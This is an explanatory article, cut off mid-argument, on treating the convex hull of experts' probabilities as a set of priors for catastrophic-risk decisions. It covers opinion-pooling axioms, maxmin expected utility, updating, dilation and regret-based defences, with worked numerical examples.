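# Using the convex hull of expert probabilities as a set of priors for catastrophic risk

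## What does it mean to use the hull of experts' probabilities as a set of priors?

The convex hull of experts' probabilities is the set containing each expert's probabilities and every weighted average of them. One proposal for making decisions when experts disagree is to use this whole set as priors, or starting probabilities, instead of settling on a single number as is usual. The proposal belongs to opinion pooling, the study of how to combine several people's opinions into one. It borrows from imprecise probability, the branch of probability theory that works with ranges and sets of probabilities, and it draws on decision theory when someone has to act on the result. The idea suits catastrophic risk because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency, and experts who look at the same thin evidence can reach very different probabilities.

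### Credences, mixtures and the hull

*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), a survey of the field, begins with three epidemiologists who disagree about whether polio will be gone by 2030. Anya is 20% sure that it will be, Bon 60% and Carys 70%. Each number is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with coherent credences about a whole range of events has a probability function. It assigns every event a number of at least 0, and it assigns 1 to the event that covers every possibility. When two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

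A mixture of several probability functions is a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Every mixture is itself a probability function. The simplest way to combine experts' probabilities is the linear pool, which uses one fixed list of weights to produce a single mixture. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, mention a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of reactor accidents that used the linear pool with equal weights.

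The hull results from refusing to choose the weights. If the experts' probability functions are p₁, …, pₙ, the hull is

H = { w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ : every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1 }.

Geometrically, the hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the experts' probabilities. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that the members of this smallest set are exactly the weighted averages of the n experts' probabilities.

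A prior is a person's probability function before new evidence arrives. A set of priors, which some authors call an ambiguity set, is a collection of probability functions that a decision-maker treats as all admissible for the decision at hand. Using the hull as a set of priors means treating every probability function in H as admissible. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any member of the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the largest.

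For a single yes-or-no event, one number fixes the whole probability function, since anyone who gives the event 0.2 must give its failure 0.8. The hull is then the interval from the lowest report to the highest, because a weighted average of the reports can take any value in that range and none outside it. Elkin and Pettigrew give the case of two people at 20% and 40%, whose collective opinion becomes the interval [0.2, 0.4]. For the three epidemiologists, the interval is [0.2, 0.7]. It includes 0.5, which none of them holds, as the mixture with weight 0.4 on Anya and 0.6 on Carys. Bon's 60% has no effect on the interval, which would be the same if Bon had said 30% or given no estimate, but one outlying colleague could widen it a lot.

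### A case with three outcomes

Catastrophes vary in severity, and with more than two outcomes the hull is more than a list of probability ranges. Suppose three experts divide the future into human extinction, a collapse of civilisation without extinction, and neither.

| | Extinction | Collapse without extinction | Neither | Either catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
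| Expert B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Expert C | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Plain average | 0.043 | 0.190 | 0.767 | 0.233 |
| Lower probability in the hull | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Upper probability in the hull | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

A mixture with weights a, b and c on the three experts gives "either catastrophe" the probability 0.10a + 0.20b + 0.40c, which ranges from 0.10 to 0.40.

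Suppose an analyst keeps only the range of the experts' probabilities for each catastrophe, 0.01 to 0.10 for extinction and 0.09 to 0.38 for collapse. The upper ends add up to 0.48, but no expert or weighted average of the experts gives a total that high. A weighted average reaches 0.10 for extinction only if all the weight is on B, who gives collapse a probability of only 0.10. It reaches 0.38 for collapse only if all the weight is on C, who gives extinction 0.02. The ranges allow the higher total because they leave out which probabilities go together.

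A more careful analyst would also record the range for "neither", whose minimum of 0.60 brings the upper probability of either catastrophe back to 0.40. The set is still too large, though, because it includes the probability function (0.10, 0.30, 0.60). This function respects all three ranges but lies outside the hull, since any member of the hull that gives extinction 0.10 must also give collapse 0.10. On a graph of extinction against collapse, the hull is a triangle with the experts at its corners, and the rectangle formed by the two catastrophe ranges has about twice its area.

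The gap between 0.40 and 0.48 is an instance of a general rule. *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, by Pelessoni and Vicig, follows the statistician Peter Walley in interpreting lower and upper probabilities as prices. Take a ticket that pays 1 if either catastrophe happens. The lower probability, 0.10, is the highest price at which someone who holds this set of priors would buy the ticket, and the upper probability, 0.40, is the lowest price at which she would sell it. At prices in between she does neither. Under Walley's consistency condition, called coherence, the buying price for two tickets together is at least the sum of their separate buying prices, while the selling price for both is at most the sum of their separate selling prices. Adding the upper probabilities of separate disasters therefore tends to overstate the upper probability that at least one happens. In the example, the lower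 probabilities add exactly, 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, because expert A gives the lowest probability to both disasters.

Pelessoni and Vicig also state Walley's lower envelope theorem, by which a system of buying prices is coherent exactly when some set of precise probability functions generates it, with each price equal to the smallest value that any member of the set assigns. The bounds from a hull are therefore coherent as long as each expert's own probabilities are.

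### Risk, ambiguity and maxmin expected utility

Decision theorists speak of risk when the chooser knows the probabilities and of ambiguity when the available information does not determine them. The standard illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Another holds 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but for both colours they prefer the urn with the known proportion.

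No single credence can explain this pattern. Someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on black must think black is less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. Since she also prefers the known urn for a bet on red, she must think red is less than 50% likely there too, but the two probabilities must add up to one. A rule that considers only the worst possible prize can't explain the pattern either, because every bet can end with $0. Yet Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes the behaviour as deliberate and orderly. He says that many people in ambiguous situations don't expect the worst, but act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

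A set of priors makes sense of the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that the person facing the unknown urn has too little information to form one prior, so she considers several possible, and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across them. Suppose that her priors put black anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and measure utility in dollars. A bet on black from the unknown urn is then worth $40 to her, a bet on red is also worth $40, and either bet on the known urn is worth $50. The general formula is

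J(f) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)).

Here f is an option, s is a possible state of the world, f(s) is the option's result in state s, u gives the utility of that result, and C is the set of priors. The sum is the ordinary expected utility of f under one prior P. The rule, maxmin expected utility, picks the option with the largest J.

In the version published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this formula from axioms about preferences. Most of the axioms are common ones, such as the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive, but two are the most important. The first is a weaker form of the independence axiom in classical expected utility theory, which says that a preference between two options survives when both are blended with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option yields the same result in every state, because a blend can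 act as a hedge. If a fair coin decides whether someone bets on black or on red from the unknown urn, her chance of winning is one half for any proportion of balls, so the bet is no longer ambiguous. The second axiom, uncertainty aversion, says that someone who is indifferent between two options finds a blend of them at least as good as either one. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if she had a utility function and a closed, convex set of priors, and the set is unique unless she is indifferent between all options.

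The hull of finitely many experts' probabilities is closed and convex, so it can formally serve as C. But the theorem derives C from one person's preferences and leaves open where a reasonable set should come from. Gilboa and Schmeidler also suggest reading C as the set of possible true distributions in a statistical problem. That reading suits the urn, whose actual proportion must be one of the 101 possible ones, better than it suits the hull, since the true distribution may lie outside it. Using the hull as C therefore needs a separate argument.

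The three experts above can illustrate what the step would change in practice. In this example, extinction has a utility of −10, collapse −1 and neither 0. A government can build shelters, which lowers utility by 0.4 in every state. If extinction would otherwise occur, the shelters give humanity a 50% chance of coming through unharmed, and in the other states they have no further effect.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Worst in the hull | Plain average |
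|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shelters | −0.19 | −1.10 | −0.58 | −1.10 | −0.62 |
| Shelters | −0.54 | −1.00 | −0.88 | −1.00 | −0.81 |

Under maxmin expected utility the government builds the shelters, and under the plain average it does not. Expert B alone accounts for the difference. Three columns are enough to find the worst case, because the expected utility under a mixture is the same weighted average of the experts' expected utilities and cannot drop below the lowest of them. An analyst who kept only the separate ranges for extinction and collapse would get a lower worst case without shelters, −1.38, from the combination (0.10, 0.38, 0.52), which no expert and no weighting of experts supports.

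### Why answer disagreement with a set?

Each expert supplies a single probability function, but Stewart and Ojea Quintana see little reason beyond convention for the group's opinion to take the same form, at least when the group is seeking a consensus. Their argument comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi (1985), in *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry*, distinguishes two meanings of consensus. It can be the agreement an inquiry reaches once evidence has settled the dispute. It can also be the agreement all parties already share, which Levi says they should identify early on so that the inquiry has a basis nobody contests.

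People who disagree can find common ground in their ordinary beliefs by keeping what they all believe and suspending judgement on the rest. The result is weaker than anyone's own view, but it does not beg the question against anybody. Levi extends this procedure to probabilities, where suspending judgement between two probability functions means ruling out neither for use in inference and decision. If all the epidemiologists give the end of polio a probability of at least 20%, they agree on that lower bound. A set of priors can represent this agreement and leave the rest open, but a single compromise figure cannot. If Anya, Bon and Carys all moved to 50%, they would be adopting a view that none of them held, without a new experiment or observation to justify the change. Levi compares this kind of consensus to the product of voting or bargaining. Stewart and Ojea Quintana concede that a group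 may sometimes want such a bargain to get on with a task.

Strict common ground would seem to exclude the mixtures too, since no expert accepts them. Levi includes them as potential resolutions of the conflict, and whether he is entitled to do so is a separate dispute.

Another worry is that Levi's argument addresses people who are about to investigate something together, whereas the person who needs a probability of extinction is more often an official who will not take part in the research and may have to act before it ends. Stewart and Ojea Quintana say that an outsider could use their construction too, but the appeal to a fair start for joint inquiry gives her less reason to do so.

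A principle from the ethics of precaution fits her position better. The precautionary principle, roughly, is that policymakers should guard against harm even when the science is uncertain. In *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007), the philosopher Martin Peterson recommends against it as a decision rule in medicine and considers it as a guide to what one should believe. Part of that guide is his ecumenical principle, under which a precautionary appraisal should consider all expert views, not only those of the most prominent or influential experts. For plain belief, this means officials must believe what every expert believes, may believe what at least some experts believe, and may not believe what no expert believes. He leaves out probabilities because he expects that any formula for reconciling the experts would give policymakers a figure more precise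 than the evidence warrants.

The danger Peterson has in mind is real. Suppose two equally reliable medical experts hold credences of 0.3 and 0.9 that a treatment relieves symptoms. An official who sees only the average, 0.6, will think the treatment more likely than not to work, and she cannot tell these two experts from a pair who both said 0.6. But this objection applies only to averages. The official can still use probabilities by adopting the union of the experts' views, the set {0.3, 0.9}, which gives a lower probability of 0.3 and an upper probability of 0.9. This also avoids an awkward feature of Peterson's own rules, which let officials believe whatever some experts believe. Officials can therefore side with the most famous expert, which the ecumenical principle was supposed to prevent.

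The union of the experts' credences contains only the two reported numbers, 0.3 and 0.9, whereas the convex hull also contains every value between them, such as 0.6. The bounds are the same in both cases, and so is the choice under maxmin expected utility. The ecumenical principle is therefore a reason to keep every expert's number and report the spread, but including the mixtures requires a separate argument. The principle also gives whoever draws up the list of experts a large say in where the bounds fall, since every expert's view counts and none counts for less.

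## Which shared judgments of the experts survive in the hull?

A judgment that all the experts share holds throughout the hull if it is linear in the probabilities. A linear judgment compares a weighted sum of the states' probabilities with a fixed number:

c(s₁)·p(s₁) + … + c(sₘ)·p(sₘ) ≥ k.

If every expert's probabilities satisfy an inequality of the form Σ c(s)p(s) ≥ k, so do those of any mixture, because the mixture's sum is a weighted average of the experts' sums, and an average of numbers that are all at least k is itself at least k. Many judgments about catastrophic risk have this form. "Extinction has a probability of at least 1%" puts a coefficient of 1 on extinction and 0 on everything else, with k = 0.01. "Collapse is at least as likely as extinction" puts 1 on collapse and −1 on extinction, with k = 0. "Option f has at least as high an expected utility as option g" uses c(s) =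 u(f(s)) − u(g(s)), also with k = 0. The judgment that catastrophe has a probability of at least 30% given some event E also fits, since it implies p(catastrophe and E) − 0.3·p(E) ≥ 0.

By a standard result in convex geometry, the hull contains exactly the probability functions that respect every linear judgment the experts share, so any function outside it violates at least one of them. For example, the function (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) for extinction, collapse and neither is outside the hull of experts A, B and C, although each of its probabilities lies within their range for that outcome. A ticket that pays 1 after a collapse and 3.5 after extinction has an expected payout of 0.125 according to A and 0.45 according to B and C. All three therefore agree that the expected payout is at most 0.45, but under (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) it is 0.65.

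A judgment that all the experts share can fail in the hull if it is not linear in the probabilities. Suppose two experts both think that a serious accident would make a later catastrophe more likely. The optimist gives the accident a probability of 0.9, and gives catastrophe 0.11 if it happens and 0.10 if it doesn't. The pessimist gives the accident 0.1, and gives catastrophe 0.90 if it happens and 0.80 if it doesn't. Under the equal mixture, catastrophe has a probability of 0.189 after an accident and 0.73 without one, so an accident now lowers the probability of catastrophe. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because the optimist thought the accident much more likely, so its occurrence shifts weight toward the optimist's low probabilities of catastrophe. The bounds still move in the direction both experts expect, since the range for catastrophe is 0.11 to 0.90 after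 an accident and 0.10 to 0.80 without one. For the same reason, two events that both experts consider independent can be dependent under a mixture. This is one argument against including mixtures in the set.

### The pooling axioms

Researchers usually study opinion pooling through axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable pooling rule should meet. Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend the best-known axioms to rules that return a set of probability functions. Let F(p₁, …, pₙ)(A) be what a rule assigns to event A. For a linear pool this is a single number, and for the hull it is the interval from the experts' lowest probability for A to their highest.

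The strong setwise function property requires the group's answer about an event to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and in the same way for every event. That is, there is one function G such that F(p₁, …, pₙ)(A) = G(p₁(A), …, pₙ(A)) for every A. The hull has this property, because G can return the interval from its smallest input to its largest. If an expert changes her mind about asteroids but not about pandemics, the group's bounds for a pandemic don't change. Among rules that return a single probability function, only linear pools have the property when there are at least three disjoint events. A weak version of the property allows G to differ from one event to the next.

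A pooling rule satisfies marginalization if dropping some distinctions before pooling gives the same answer as dropping them afterwards. Formally, F(p₁, …, pₙ)(A) = F(p₁′, …, pₙ′)(A), where pᵢ′ is expert i's probability function restricted to a smaller family of events that includes A. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that marginalization is equivalent to the weak setwise function property, and the hull satisfies both.

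Geometric pooling breaks the condition. It multiplies the experts' probabilities for each state, each raised to the power of that expert's weight, and rescales the results to add up to one. With equal weights on experts A and B, pooling their probabilities for "either catastrophe" and its complement gives the event a probability of 0.143. If the analyst instead pools their probabilities for extinction, collapse and neither, then adds the first two, she gets 0.130. The hull gives 0.10 to 0.20 both ways.

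Two further axioms protect complete agreement:

- Zero preservation: if pᵢ(A) = 0 for every expert, then F(p₁, …, pₙ)(A) = 0.
- Unanimity: if every pᵢ is the same function p, then F(p₁, …, pₙ) = p.

The hull meets both, because a weighted average of zeros is zero and a weighted average of identical functions is the same function again.

The remaining axioms are about evidence. A likelihood function λ gives each state s a number λ(s) that expresses how strongly someone would expect the evidence if s were the true state. Updating p on the evidence produces

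p\*(s) = p(s)·λ(s) / Σₜ p(t)·λ(t).

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating every expert and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating, F(p₁\*, …, pₙ\*) = F\*(p₁, …, pₙ), where F\* is the pool after the same update. The hull is externally Bayesian when updating a set of priors means updating each member.

Individualwise Bayesianity is a similar condition for evidence that only one expert receives. It requires that pooling after only that expert updates give the same result as updating the pooled opinion: F(p₁, …, pₖ\*, …, pₙ) = F\*(p₁, …, pₙ). The hull fails this condition because, if two experts hold the same p and one updates to p\*, the hull contains everything between p and p\*, whereas updating the pooled opinion would leave only p\*. Stewart and Ojea Quintana welcome the failure, since evidence that only one member has seen is not common ground, but it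 is a drawback for anyone who wants the group to benefit from what each expert privately knows.

The last axiom is confirmational irrelevance preservation. If pᵢ(A | B) = pᵢ(A) for every expert, then learning B should leave the group's set of probabilities for A unchanged. The hull satisfies this axiom even when A and B are not independent under some of its mixtures. Conditional on B, each mixture still gives A a weighted average of the experts' unchanged probabilities. The weights may shift, so an individual mixture's probability for A can change, but the interval of probabilities across the hull stays the same.

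The table compares the hull with the three standard rules that return one probability function. The multiplicative pool has no weights. For each state, it multiplies the experts' probabilities together with that of a fixed calibrating function, then rescales the products to sum to one. "No" means the rule fails the test in general, although a pool that puts all its weight on one expert can pass some tests.

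| Condition | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplicative pool | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong setwise function property | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weak setwise function property | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Marginalization | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Zero preservation | Yes | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | Yes |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | No | Yes |
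| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Confirmational irrelevance | No | No | No | Yes |

Geometric and multiplicative pools satisfy zero preservation trivially because they normally apply only to experts who give every state a positive probability. The multiplicative pool is not externally Bayesian because it counts shared evidence once for each expert who has updated on it.

The hull does best in the table, but two things weaken the comparison. First, some of the axioms are easier for a set to meet. A rule that ignores the experts and always returns every probability function fails unanimity and zero preservation, but it still commutes with updating on any likelihood that is positive in every state. Second, the hull's results don't depend on its mixtures. Stewart and Ojea Quintana note that the set containing only the experts' own functions passes the same seven tests and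 also preserves independence. The table therefore supports responding to disagreement with a set, but it is neutral on whether that set should be convex.

### Learning before pooling and pooling before learning

The proof that the hull is externally Bayesian is short. Write Lᵢ for Σₛ pᵢ(s)·λ(s), which measures how strongly expert i expected the evidence, and assume that no Lᵢ is zero. Take any mixture p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ. Updating it gives

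p\*(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ·pᵢ(s)·λ(s) / Σⱼ wⱼ·Lⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ·pᵢ\*(s), with vᵢ = wᵢ·Lᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ·Lⱼ.

The new weights vᵢ are non-negative and add up to one, so the updated mixture is a mixture of the updated experts. Conversely, any weights vᵢ on the updated experts can be obtained by starting from weights wᵢ proportional to vᵢ/Lᵢ. Every mixture of updated experts is therefore an updated mixture, and the two sets are the same.

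The formula also explains why a linear pool fails the test. Updating moves weight towards the experts who gave the evidence a higher probability, but a linear pool uses the same weights every time it combines opinions. Suppose two experts have credences of 0.02 and 0.40 in a catastrophe, and new evidence is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

| | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
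|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.02 | 0.058 |
| Expert 2 | 0.40 | 0.667 |
| Average first, then update | 0.21 | 0.444 |
| Update first, then average | – | 0.362 |
| Hull, in either order | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.058 to 0.667 |

Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, give several reasons for wanting the order of learning and pooling not to matter. One is protection against manipulation. With a linear pool, whoever decides when to release the evidence can decide whether the official figure is 0.444 or 0.362.

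Another is an argument by Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak that a bookmaker can exploit a group whose pooling and learning do not commute. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.3 if the catastrophe is coming and 0.1 if it isn't, and the averaged opinion gives the evidence a probability of 0.142. Today the group will pay 0.444 for a ticket that pays 1 in a catastrophe, with the sale void unless the evidence appears. If it does appear, the experts update separately, average again and sell the ticket back for 0.362, a loss of 0.082. To profit in the other case too, the bookmaker pays the group 0.043 for a promise of 0.05 if the evidence doesn't appear. He then gains about 0.039 if it appears and 0.007 if it doesn't. A group that uses the hull avoids this loss, because it would pay at most 0.058 for the ticket under the first agreement and, once the evidence had appeared, would not sell it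 for less than 0.667.

All of this assumes that the experts agree about what the evidence means. Suppose expert 1 thinks the evidence is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, while expert 2 thinks it is equally likely either way. Expert 1 moves from 0.02 to 0.058, expert 2 stays at 0.40, and the hull of their updated credences runs from 0.058 to 0.40. An analyst who pooled only the original credences has no single likelihood to apply to them. If she applies every likelihood to every credence, she gets a range from 0.02 to 0.667. The lower end combines expert 1's credence with expert 2's reading of the evidence, and the upper end combines expert 2's credence with expert 1's reading.

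She can avoid the problem if the experts state their probabilities for the evidence as well as for the catastrophe. The evidence is then an event in every expert's probability function, so conditioning on it is the same operation for all of them, and the two orders again give the same range, 0.058 to 0.40. A survey that asks only for the probability of catastrophe doesn't collect enough information to do this.

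Some learning does not fit Bayes' rule neatly. In Richard Jeffrey's example, an observer sees a coat by candlelight, and it looks blue, but she cannot be sure. Jeffrey conditioning lets her change her probabilities for the possible colours Eᵢ without making any of them certain, while her probabilities conditional on each colour stay the same: q(A) = Σᵢ q(Eᵢ)·p(A | Eᵢ). Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that taking the hull commutes with this rule if the experts share Bayes factors, the ratios of new odds to old odds, because a shared Bayes factor plays the same role as a shared likelihood.

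The hull doesn't commute with Jeffrey conditioning if the experts instead adopt the same new probabilities. Suppose two experts have priors (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/8, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8) over four states, and both raise their probability for the first two states together to 2/3. Updating the equal mixture of their priors gives the first state 2/9 and the third 4/21, or about 0.190. The only mixture of the two updated experts that gives the first state 2/9 gives the third 16/81, or about 0.198, so the updated mixture is outside the hull of the updated experts. The first expert started at 1/2 and doubled the odds, while the second started at 5/8 and multiplied them by only 1.2, so they responded to evidence of different strengths. Choosing the new probability function closest to the old one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, generalises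 Jeffrey conditioning, so it doesn't commute with the hull either.

The hull commutes with both Bayes' rule and imaging, a rule for supposing that something were true. Updating each expert and then taking the hull gives the same set as taking the hull and then updating it. Imaging moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar world or worlds in which the supposition holds. Each new probability is a fixed weighted sum of old ones, so every mixture keeps its weights. Linear pools commute only with imaging and geometric pools only with Bayes' rule, and no rule that returns a single probability function commutes with both.

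If pooling can only widen a set, the experts need evidence to narrow it. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, restate a theorem by Schervish and Seidenfeld that shows when evidence will do so. The theorem applies to the hull of finitely many experts who agree about which events have probability zero. If every member of the hull is updated by Bayes' rule on the same increasingly detailed evidence, then each member assigns probability one to the largest disagreement between any two members shrinking to zero. Stewart and Nielsen also prove a version for Jeffrey conditioning. They consider these results a partial reply to the complaint that a set is too weak a consensus to be useful. The reply is less reassuring for extinction, because the theorem concerns the limit of an endless stream of observations and the decision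 about shelters can't wait for it.

### When either answer widens the set

In the short run, evidence can push the bounds apart. The two experts above started 0.38 apart and ended 0.61 apart, because the evidence moved the less confident one by only a few percentage points. If the evidence had not appeared, their range would have narrowed slightly, to 0.016 to 0.341. It seems reasonable that the effect on the range depends on whether the evidence appears.

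Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, use the word dilation for a set of priors whose bounds on an event become strictly wider after every possible answer to a question. This can happen with just a fair coin and two experts who disagree. Suppose both experts agree that a coin is fair and that its toss is independent of some event X, such as the failure of a dam. Expert 1 gives X a probability of 0.1 and expert 2 gives it 0.9. Someone tosses the coin out of sight and reports only whether the coin and X "match", which means either heads and X or tails and no X.

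| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and X | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Heads and no X | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tails and X | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Tails and no X | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Match | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads, after learning that they match | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Heads, after learning that they don't match | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Before the report, every member of the hull assigns heads a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.9, whichever report arrives. The hull preserved the experts' agreement about the coin because that agreement was linear. But the experts disagreed about the probability of heads conditional on each report, and updating uses those conditional probabilities.

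If the coin matches X, it landed heads exactly when X occurs, so each expert must now give heads the same probability as X, and the experts disagree about X. Their opinions on X don't change, because a match with a fair coin is no evidence about the dam. An equal linear pool would keep heads at 0.5, but only because 0.1 and 0.9 average to 0.5.

*Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013) reports a theorem of Seidenfeld and Wasserman that dilation can occur only if the set of priors includes a probability function on which the event and the report are independent. The equal mixture of the two experts' functions meets this condition, though neither expert's own function does, since each expert changes her probability for heads by 0.4 on hearing the report.

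A better choice of bounds would not avoid the problem, because dilation can occur with any set of priors that expresses real disagreement, whether or not it includes the mixtures. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that anyone who accepts that fair coins exist and wants to rule out dilation must give up upper and lower probabilities that differ in any interesting way. The dam example suggests why. If two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01 and 0.10, both figures are below one half, so learning whether a fair coin matched the catastrophe would not dilate the coin's probability. But the event "the catastrophe happens or a 47% lottery comes up" has a probability of about 0.475 for one expert and 0.523 for the other, and learning whether the coin matched that event does dilate the coin's probability.

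People differ on how bad this is. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) traces the discomfort to the expectation that learning should sharpen an inference at least some of the time. In the coin example, the wider bounds seem to accurately reflect where the experts now stand. Decisions are a harder problem. Under maxmin expected utility, a ticket that pays $100 on heads is worth $50 before the report and $10 after either report. Someone who foresees this and must price the ticket later would pay up to $40 not to hear the report. A rule that makes free information worth avoiding needs some defence, and that defence can't be that the information is confusing, because she knows exactly what it would do.

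One response is to use a different updating rule. Lecture slides from NC State (2022) compare two rules on an example by the statistician Andrew Gelman. Its fair coin corresponds to the experts' coin, and its fight between a boxer and a wrestler corresponds to the dam. Nobody knows anything about the fight, so the boxer's probability of winning has bounds of 0 and 1. If each member of the set is updated by Bayes' rule, learning whether the coin and the fight match widens the coin's bounds to 0 and 1 too. Dempster's rule, from the theory of belief functions, avoids this but narrows the boxer's bounds to exactly 0.5 whether or not they match. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* describes such a contraction as knowledge that seems to come from nowhere.

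More recent proposals look for a middle way. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies updating procedures that narrow the bounds, partly because Bayes' rule can cause dilation. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds further layers of confidence on top of the set of priors and claims that the top layer implies opinions about the original event that effectively do not dilate, though part of the case rests on a conjecture. The simple proof above that pooling and learning commute assumes Bayes' rule, so any other updating rule would need a new proof.

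### Bets that no member regrets

Elkin (2021), in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, defends the hull on practical grounds. Like de Finetti, and like Walley in his interpretation of lower and upper probabilities, he treats a probability as a price. Someone whose credence in X is 0.3 will pay up to 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 if X occurs, and will sell such a ticket for 0.3 or more. Her regret is max(u − 0.3, 0) if she buys at price u, and max(0.3 − u, 0) if she sells at u. This is the amount by which she thinks she has overpaid or undercharged at the time of the deal, before anyone knows whether X occurs.

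The criterion he calls No Regrets applies these measures to a group. Let the group's buying price for a ticket on X be its lower probability, F⁻(X), and its selling price its upper probability, F⁺(X). For every event and every member i,

max(F⁻(X) − pᵢ(X), 0) = 0 and max(pᵢ(X) − F⁺(X), 0) = 0.

The group must never buy the ticket for more than any member thinks it is worth, or sell it for less. The hull meets this condition because the most the group will pay, F⁻, is the lowest of the members' credences, and the least it will accept, F⁺, is the highest. A linear pool has one price for buying and selling. With credences of 0.02 and 0.40 and equal weights, that price is 0.21, so expert 1 thinks the group overpays by 0.19 when it buys, and expert 2 thinks it undercharges by 0.19 when it sells.

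Elkin shows that it doesn't help averaging to require only that no member regret the group's purchases, whatever they think of its sales. If the members all disagree, the average is at or below every credence only when the lowest one has all the weight, and the group's credence is then just that member's.

He illustrates the idea with a couple buying a used car. One partner thinks it is worth the asking price of $10,000, and the other thinks it is worth at most $6,000. They compromise and offer $8,000, which the second partner regrets almost immediately. A neighbour who is a professional car appraiser then tells them that it was worth at most $6,000. This ending suits his point, but if the neighbour had valued the car at $12,000, a cautious couple would have missed a bargain.

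Elkin also cites an experiment by Weaver and Frederick, in which people who had learned that a box of candy sold for $4.00 at a cinema asked $2.88 on average to sell one, while people without a box offered $1.54. The gap was smaller when the quoted price was lower, which suggests that people were avoiding bad deals more than losses. In another experiment, by Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian, pairs of people offered less than individuals did for a bet on an urn of unknown composition. These results make it psychologically believable that groups are regret-averse, but they don't show that groups ought to be, and Elkin leaves open whether groups dislike bad deals as individuals do.

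The weak point of the criterion is that a group can satisfy it by never betting. The two experts above will not buy a ticket for more than 0.02 or sell one for less than 0.40, so they do nothing at any price in between, and adding a member can widen this range but never narrow it. Elkin replies that regret over a missed bet is a different emotion, which arises only after the outcome is known. This is hard to accept, because if somebody offers the group a ticket for 0.10, expert 2 can immediately work out that refusing it forgoes an expected gain of 0.30. Elkin's functions count this forgone gain as zero because they compare each deal only with making no deal.

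Vacuous bounds satisfy No Regrets, since a group that buys only at 0 and sells only at 1 can never overpay. Elkin's boundedness condition rules them out by keeping the pooled opinion within the range of the members' opinions. Together the two conditions fix the lower and upper probability of each event at the members' lowest and highest credences in it. They place no requirement on the probabilities in between, and Elkin adopts convexity only for mathematical convenience.

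Abstaining is also harder to define for a catastrophe, because a government that does nothing is still exposed to it. In the shelter example, shelters cost 0.4 units of utility and save an expected 5 if extinction would otherwise occur, so building them is like paying 0.08 for a ticket that pays 1 in that event. The lowest credence in extinction is expert A's 0.01, so a group that follows No Regrets would refuse the ticket. Maxmin expected utility, applied to the same hull, recommends the shelters, because it compares the lowest expected utility of each option and the group already bears the risk. Experts A and C then expect net losses of 0.35 and 0.30. If the government doesn't build the shelters, expert B expects to be worse off by 0.10, so No Regrets shifts the regret from A and C to B instead of preventing it.

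## Should the set include mixtures that no expert holds?

The pooling axioms hold with or without the mixtures, and No Regrets constrains only the ends of the range, so neither determines whether the set should include probability functions that no expert holds. The alternative to the hull is the bare set, which contains only the experts' own functions. If one expert gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.5, only the hull contains a function that gives it 0.3. Levi gave the main argument for the hull. His critics reply that the added functions violate judgments the experts share and can permit choices that no expert would make.

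### Levi's argument for the mixtures

Suspending judgment about an ordinary claim is familiar. Someone who doesn't know whether a bridge is safe treats both answers as possible. Levi cannot treat credences in quite this way, because he thinks they are neither true nor false, so a person torn between 0.1 and 0.5 is not wondering which number is true. He looks instead at what people do with credences, which is to calculate expected utilities and to reason from evidence. As Stewart and Ojea Quintana present it, his argument has three premises and a conclusion:

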